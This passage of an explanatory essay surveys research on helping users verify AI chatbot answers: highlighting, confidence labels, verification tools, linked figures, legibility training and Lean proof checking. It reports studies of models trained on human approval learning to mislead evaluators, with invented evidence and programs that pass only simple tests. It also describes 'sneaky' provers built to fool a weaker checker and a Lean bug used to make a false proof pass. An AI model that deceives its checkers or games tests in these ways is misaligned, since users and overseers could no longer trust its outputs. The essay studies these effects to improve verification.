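Students with highlighting took an average of 47 seconds per answer, compared with 62 seconds for those without it. They accepted 84% of the right answers, compared with 79% without highlighting, but rejected only 55% of the wrong ones, compared with 72%. Highlighting made checking faster partly by making all answers more convincing. A wrong answer can use the right numbers in the wrong calculation, and highlighting the numbers may distract the reader from the calculation.

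At these rates, highlighting increases the number of correct decisions if the AI is right more than about 75% of the time. Suppose it is right 90% of the time. Over 100 answers, highlighting would save 25 minutes and prevent five wrongful rejections, but people would accept about two more wrong answers. If a wrongful rejection costs $5 and the user's time is worth $20 an hour, highlighting is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer costs less than about $20. It would therefore suit arithmetic for a quiz but not for a medicine dose.

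#### Contradictions

Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting contradictions within an answer. Three of the 12 explanations that supported wrong answers in their experiment contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. Most readers either missed the contradictions or ignored them, so highlighting them could help, though the experiment didn't test this. A reader could confirm such a contradiction without leaving the page.

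### What "85% confident" means

Everyone Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted to know how confident a chatbot was. One person said it would help them decide "how much research I should put in myself". But they disagreed about what confidence meant, and several changed their interpretation during the interview. The table applies four of their interpretations to an answer with 20 claims and a confidence label of 85%.

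| Interpretation | What the user would conclude |
|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | There is a 15% chance that it is wrong |
| The share of the answer that is accurate | Three of the 20 claims are wrong |
| The share of the answer based on the cited source | Three claims came from somewhere else and may be true or false |
| A sign that the AI has already checked | There is no need to check |

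These interpretations lead to different decisions. Under the first, a two-minute check that catches 70% of errors is worthwhile if a wrong answer would cost more than about $6. Someone who holds the last interpretation would never check. A chatbot could reduce this confusion by explaining what its percentage measures, but the percentage is useful only if answers rated 85% are right about 85% of the time.

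In June 2025 Warren and colleagues tested labels for chatbot answers with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, calculating the acceleration of a block, or taking the blood-pressure drug labetalol. Some answers were wrong. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. One group saw only the answer. Others also saw a label of high or low confidence, a figure of 85% or 30%, icons for sources, or icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

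The researchers varied the confidence label independently of whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong ones at 3.63. Answers labeled high confidence averaged 3.77, and those labeled low confidence averaged 3.62. The label therefore affected people's ratings about as much as correctness did, though both effects were small.

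Trust also differed little between the designs. It was slightly higher with word labels and source icons than with percentages, although most of the people interviewed had preferred percentages. Participants trusted the medical answers less than the others. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence labels had less influence on medical questions, but they found no significant difference between topics in how much the labels affected perceived accuracy.

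Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the differences in trust between the designs disappeared. Trust rose by about half a point if the answer was right and fell by 1.4 points if it was wrong. People who know the right answer no longer need a label, so this doesn't show that labels are useless. A user at home has to decide whether to trust an answer before knowing if it is right, so the small effects from before the reveal matter more. The experiment measured what people thought of a screenshot, not clicks, the time a check took or correct decisions.

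### A friendly chatbot with a button for checking

A chatbot's tone can also affect how much people trust it. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested tone and verification tools together in an experiment with 477 people, who believed they were helping to test a new health assistant. The assistant gave them false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. This fits the earlier finding that people were more likely to accept a warm chatbot's wrong answers.

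Some participants saw an icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Two other groups had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer. Clicking it was required in one group and optional in the other. A fourth group had neither the icon nor the button. The icon alone didn't help, and trust fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who had a choice clicked it, and people who verified the information were less likely to accept the false claims.

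The experiment measured credibility, clicks and belief in false claims. The chatbot's information was always false, so the experiment couldn't test whether the button would also lead people to reject true answers. People who chose to click may have been more suspicious from the start. Each participant asked only one question, so the share who click could be much lower among people who have seen the same button hundreds of times.

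### Spending five checks

A user who has time for only a few checks needs to know which parts of an answer to check. *U-Lens* asked 18 people to review AI-written biographies, explanations of historical events or scientific explanations before passing them to a teammate. Each person reviewed two texts and could make only five checks on each, such as opening a Wikipedia page or asking another model.

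For one text, participants saw a label of low, medium or high support beside every sentence. For the other, they used U-Lens, which lists doubtful passages in order of priority. Clicking on a passage brings up an explanation of the possible error, such as the AI confusing two locations, and a suggested way to check it.

| Average result | Confidence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
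| Time per check | 3.52 minutes | 2.65 minutes |
| Checks spent on passages without errors, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgments | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The reductions in time and wasted checks were statistically reliable, but the difference in correct judgments wasn't. Participants also found the task less mentally demanding with U-Lens. Since both versions used the same software to score individual statements, much of the improvement probably came from how U-Lens displayed uncertainty. When a label covers a long sentence, readers have to work out which part might be wrong.

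U-Lens could also make people overlook errors in sentences it doesn't mark. One participant said of an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". The figures above cover only the checks people made, so they don't show how many errors remained in the text. Users could get some idea of what the software misses by checking a few unmarked sentences at random.

### Time per correct decision

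Three of these studies measured both time and correct decisions. For the first two, we assume in the table that the AI is right 90% of the time, because the AIs in the experiments were wrong far more often than current ones. The U-Lens figures use the results as measured.

| Addition | What researchers compared it with | Minutes per correct decision without it | Minutes per correct decision with it |
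|---|---|---|---|
| Source links (Kim and colleagues) | An answer with an explanation | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Highlighting of the facts used (Nguyen and colleagues) | The same answer without highlighting | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| A ranked list of doubtful passages (*U-Lens*) | Confidence labels on sentences | 5.6 | 3.7 |

Highlighting the facts an answer uses lowered the time per correct decision, but it also made people miss more errors. That measure treats rejecting a correct answer and missing an error as equally bad, so a design can score well by getting people to accept answers quickly. The ranked list is more promising because it saved time without reducing the share of correct judgments. But the evidence comes from 18 people, and the list was compared with confidence labels, not plain text.

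Source links raised the time per correct decision. At the same assumed accuracy, users with links took about 24 minutes longer to judge 100 answers and made about two more correct decisions. Each extra correct decision took about 11 minutes of the user's time, worth nearly $4. That time is worth spending when a mistake would be expensive, but not for most everyday questions.

None of the other experiments in this section measured both time and correct decisions, so it is still unknown whether excerpts beside each claim, colors on doubtful phrases, confidence percentages or a verification button lower the time per correct decision. Excerpts are probably the best candidate to test, because they spare the user from finding the passage but still let the user compare it with the claim.

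## Producing answers that come with an easy test

Besides adding material alongside an answer, as the last section described, developers can change the answer itself so that it comes with a test that a lay user, or a program the user trusts, can run quickly. This can work because checking a solution is sometimes far easier than finding one.

### When checking is easier than solving

A hard sudoku can take half an hour to solve. Without knowing who filled in a grid or how, a person can check it just by confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9, and that the printed digits are unchanged. At four seconds for each of the 27 groups, this takes about two minutes.

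The factors of a large number are another example. Someone looking for two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 might try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and would succeed only at the 23rd prime, 83. Someone given the answer "83 × 97" can check it on a calculator in ten seconds. With numbers hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply the factors in an instant, but finding them can take enormous computing power.

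Some everyday requests also have this form. Suppose a café owner asks a chatbot for a weekly roster in which every shift has two people, nobody works more than five days and three employees get particular days off. Working out such a roster might take an hour of trial and error, but checking it takes a few minutes of counting.

The advantage disappears if the owner asks for the cheapest possible roster. The owner can add up the wages, but can't confirm that no cheaper roster exists without searching for one. Users also can't check facts about the world by calculation alone. To confirm when Bob Marley's house became a museum, they need a record from the time. And if a tenant asks whether a rent increase is fair, there may be no agreed rule to test the answer against.

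Mathematicians face the same limit. The research group Epoch AI notes that some open problems can be solved by finding a concrete object, such as a graph, that is hard to find but easy to check. Most require a proof of a general statement. So for most questions, someone has to write the answer so that it comes with an easy test.

### Linking figures to the data they came from

Many answers restate figures from a table, such as a bank statement or a set of match statistics, and finding each figure in the table takes the reader a lot of time. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduces SymGen, a method that spares the reader most of this searching. The model receives a table in which every cell has a name, and it writes the cell's name where it would normally write a figure. An ordinary program then replaces each name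 with the cell's contents. In the finished text, the reader can hover over a number to see its cell highlighted in the table.

A program copies the figures, so the model can't misquote a cell, but it can reference the wrong one. In 20 basketball summaries, more than 99% of the references pointed to the right cell. Searching the table for matching values after the text was written found the right cell less than half the time, presumably because the same number often appears in several places.

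The researchers then asked 60 people to check four summaries each against the statistics. Two of the four had links, and each summary had an even chance of containing a wrong figure. People took an average of 1.98 minutes with links and 2.50 minutes without. They were equally good at telling whether there was an error, so the time per correct decision fell by about a fifth with links. They also felt slightly more confident when they had links.

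The planted errors were the kind that this method helps users catch. In one practice example, the text gave the basketball player Stephen Curry 38 points instead of 37. Moving the cursor over the 38 showed that it was his team's three-point shooting percentage. Links are less useful when the mistake is in the words around the number. If a summary says that a player scored "30 points, a season best", the 30 may link to the right cell even though nothing in the table supports "season best". The table itself may also be wrong.

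A weaker model can give worse answers when it uses cell names. On 32 questions about companies' finances, GPT-3.5 gave acceptable answers 94% of the time when it wrote normally and 66% when it used cell names. GPT-4's rate fell by at most six percentage points.

Lay users can get a similar benefit by asking a chatbot for a spreadsheet in which every total is a formula. They can then click on a total to see which cells it adds up, which they couldn't do if the chatbot had typed in the number. For written sources, they can ask for quotations that link to the right place in the document, as described in the last section.

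### Training a model to show reasoning that a weaker checker can follow

Links help with figures, but many answers depend on reasoning, such as the steps an AI took to work out a tax bill. Reasoning is legible if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any mistakes. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* that training a model only to get right answers can make its reasoning less legible. Their model got better at grade-school math problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those the model wrote before the training.

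Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model against a much weaker one, whose initial training had used about a thousandth of the computing power. They repeated three steps over several rounds:

1. The weaker model, or checker, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The stronger model writes solutions in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for right solutions that the checker rates highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the checker rates highly.
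3. The researchers add these solutions to the checker's training material, so that the same tricks are less likely to work in the next round.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A sneaky solution from the first round contained the false equation 5 × 9 = 36. One from the third round gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both of these multiplications are correct, so the reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

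Over the rounds, people with the same 45-second limit became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those from before the training, and more of them were right. But the model's accuracy rose only about half as much as when the researchers trained it for right answers alone.

Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at 60% with the tax and 80% without it. At those rates, legibility would have to help users catch far more errors to be worthwhile. Of 100 answers, the more accurate model gets 20 wrong. If a user catches 20% of those errors, 16 remain. The legible model gets 40 wrong, so the user would have to catch 60% of its errors to end up with the same 16.

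Kim and Lee avoid the loss by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution in a form that is easier to check, without changing the answer. The first model alone got 57.0% of problems right, and the pair got 56.9%. A single model trained in much the same way as Kirchner and colleagues' got 22.3%. These rates are low partly because the models were small and old. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. Because rewriting preserves the first model's mistakes, it helps only if it makes them easier to see.

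The reasoning of current models could probably benefit from rewriting. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gave weaker models parts of 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models and found that the reasoning of the leading open models helped them relatively little. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people found summaries of a model's reasoning easier to follow than the reasoning itself, but a summary can be easier to follow because it leaves out the step that went wrong.

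This kind of training also requires problems with known answers. Both teams used only school mathematics, so their results don't show whether the training would make medical or legal advice easier to check.

### Proofs that a program checks

A weaker model can still mistake a convincing solution for a correct one. A proof checker avoids this problem by applying fixed rules of logic. Lean, a widely used checker, is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical proofs as code. Its core program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps or from the axioms, the basic assumptions of mathematics.

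In August 2026, AI agents from Anthropic used Lean to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's original proof, published in 1995, was 129 pages long and took months to check, and reviewers found a serious gap in an earlier version. The Lean proof has 13 million lines and took 11 days to write. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* says the proof contains no placeholders for unproved steps.

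Readers can trust the result without reading 13 million lines, but they still have to know what the program checked. According to Lean's reference manual, the software can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement the reader had in mind. For example, a reader might want a proof that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 grams and so on can balance any whole number of grams in exactly one way, if weights may go on both pans. A proof that they can balance any whole number of grams would pass the check without showing that there is only one way to do it.

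Anthropic used a program called a comparator to confirm that its theorem matched the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. The reader then needs to understand or trust only that statement. Someone who remembers school algebra could probably follow it with a little help, because it involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. Other theorems depend on layers of definitions that a lay reader can't judge.

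Specialists also have to check formal statements. In 2025 the AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nguyễn (2025) asked on a Lean forum, in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, whether the result was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied that someone who cared about Erdős's problems first had to confirm the formal statement, which seemed to have an issue.

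The checker can also have faults. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a bug that made Lean contradict itself. Lean evaluated the same piece of text as empty by one method and as containing words by another. Anyone can prove anything from a contradiction, and the firm used this one to write a short, nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as correct.

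Listing the fake proof's assumptions exposed the trick, because the list included an extra axiom that amounts to trusting Lean's compiler. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't rely on the same trick. Users can also set Lean's comparator to run a second checker, and a false proof would then have to exploit faults in both checkers. The manual recommends the comparator for AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed.

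Few lay users ask for theorems, but programs can check some everyday answers much as they check proofs. If someone has written the rules for a housing benefit as code, a program can test whether a chatbot applied them correctly. The user still has to know whether the code matches the law and whether the facts entered are right.

### Training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing

Developers commonly improve chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, software learns to predict their judgments, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the software scores highly. If the raters miss mistakes, this training can reward answers whose mistakes are easy to miss.

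*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking people to judge a model's answers from before and after such training. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The table counts a wrong answer as caught if the person didn't approve it.

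| Task and what the training rewarded | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers caught before training | Wrong answers caught after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, predicted human judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 59% | 35% |
| Reading questions, predicted preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 | 53% | 30% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 70% | 52% |

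People approved more answers after the training, but the answers were hardly more likely to be right. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) notes that correctness fell by 1.8 points in the second case. The evaluators made no less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. This weakens the earlier advice to test a program by using it, since training can produce programs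 that work only on the simple cases a user is likely to try.

The models were small by current standards, and the programming test used a stand-in for human approval. But when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem seems to come from what the training rewards rather than from training in general.

Later work found related effects. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a shopping-advice test, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) links RLHF to chatbots' tendency to agree with users, described earlier.

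People don't necessarily prefer answers that are easier to check. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) showed 50 people solutions in six formats, some with a planted error. The most popular format gave a plan and then carried it out, but people located only 57% of the errors in it, compared with 95% in plain step-by-step reasoning. They also wrongly suspected 19% of the correct solutions that began with a plan and 8% of the correct plain ones. Each person judged only one solution per format in this part of the study, so the difference in false alarms depends on a handful of people.

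A user who wants to check the reasoning can ask for plain numbered steps. A high approval rating for a chatbot is weak evidence that its errors are easy to find. By contrast, persuasive writing can't influence the result when a user multiplies the proposed factors of 8,051 or runs a Lean proof through the proof checker.

### One check for a million readers

If a million people each spend two minutes checking the same claim, the checking takes about 33,000 hours in total. One person who checks it and publishes the result spends two minutes plus the time to write it up.

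The actual saving is smaller because few readers check anything. In Pew's study, Google users clicked a link in an AI summary 1% of the time. If the same share of readers checked the claim, they would spend about 330 hours in total. Most of the benefit of a published check goes to the other 990,000 people, who would otherwise rely on an unchecked claim.

Readers who don't check a claim may be acting sensibly. Suppose a million people read a claim that has a 9% chance of being wrong, an error would cost each of them $1, and a two-minute check exposes 70% of errors. Checking would save a reader about 6 cents on average but take 67 cents' worth of time, so no single reader has a good reason to do it. If everyone saw the result, though, one check would save the readers a total of $63,000 on average. That check could also be much more thorough, since a specialist who spent 100 hours on it at $200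 an hour would cost two cents per reader.

Shared checking works only for claims that many people encounter, so nobody will publish a check of advice about one person's lease. Google's Overviews are seldom worded the same way twice, so a published check has to cover a single claim, such as a museum's opening date, rather than a whole answer. If a shared check is wrong, it misleads everyone who relies on it.

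| Who checks | Reason to check well | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| The AI provider | Errors may drive users away | Its users bear most of the losses, and admitting doubt may reduce trust |
| An independent auditor | Fees and reputation | It may please the client, or exaggerate problems that it sells remedies for |
| Volunteers | Interest in the subject, standing among peers | They choose famous or enjoyable questions and may not finish |
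| The user | An error costs them directly | They may lack the skill to find it |

Providers can correct an error for all their users at once, and they know which questions come up most often. But Wen and colleagues warn that developers who look over a few examples can be misled like any other reader. A provider's check is more credible when others can repeat it. Anthropic, for example, published its full proof, so outsiders can run Lean on it.

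Outside auditors can find faults that a developer has missed. Trail of Bits sells code reviews, and its post about the Lean bug ends with an invitation to hire the firm, so it had a commercial reason to publicize what it found. The Lean team merged a first fix about three hours after the firm's report and resolved the rest within five days. One report helped everyone who installed the new version. An auditor has worse incentives if it depends on the provider for its next contract. Audits of AI search measure how often answers are wrong, which doesn't tell a reader whether a particular answer is right.

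Volunteers can bring expert knowledge at no charge. Buzzard spotted a possible problem with the Erdős statement within an hour of the first forum post, although he said he hadn't read it carefully. But volunteers have limited time, and AI makes it easy to produce work that needs checking. Even in 1908, a prize for proving Fermat's Last Theorem attracted 621 incorrect attempts in its first year. Readers may also assume that volunteers have checked something when nobody has. Anyone who noticed that the Wikipedia article gave two different years for the Marley museum could correct it.

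### The case for leaving responsibility with users

Users know what they plan to do with an answer, so they can judge how serious an error would be. A provider often can't tell whether someone asking about a maximum dose is writing a quiz or about to give medicine to a child. If it checked both answers equally, it would check the quiz answer too much or the medicine answer too little. Users also know facts about their own situation that they may not have mentioned.

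Making providers responsible for every error also has risks. Providers might refuse useful questions or add so many caveats that readers stop noticing them. They would also gain more power to decide what counts as true on disputed subjects.

The argument is much weaker when users can't carry out the check. Making people responsible for errors doesn't give them the knowledge to find those errors, and training a model on approval can make its errors harder to find.

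It makes more sense to assign each check to whoever can do it for the most people with the least effort. Before a reader sees an answer, the provider's software can test whether links open and quotations appear in their sources. Auditors can measure error rates by subject, which users need for the decision rule but can't easily measure themselves. Specialists and volunteers can check claims that appear in thousands of answers.

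Users would still have to decide whether a verified claim answers their question. A tenant reading about rent increases, for example, would need to check which country, date and type of lease the rule covers before relying on it.
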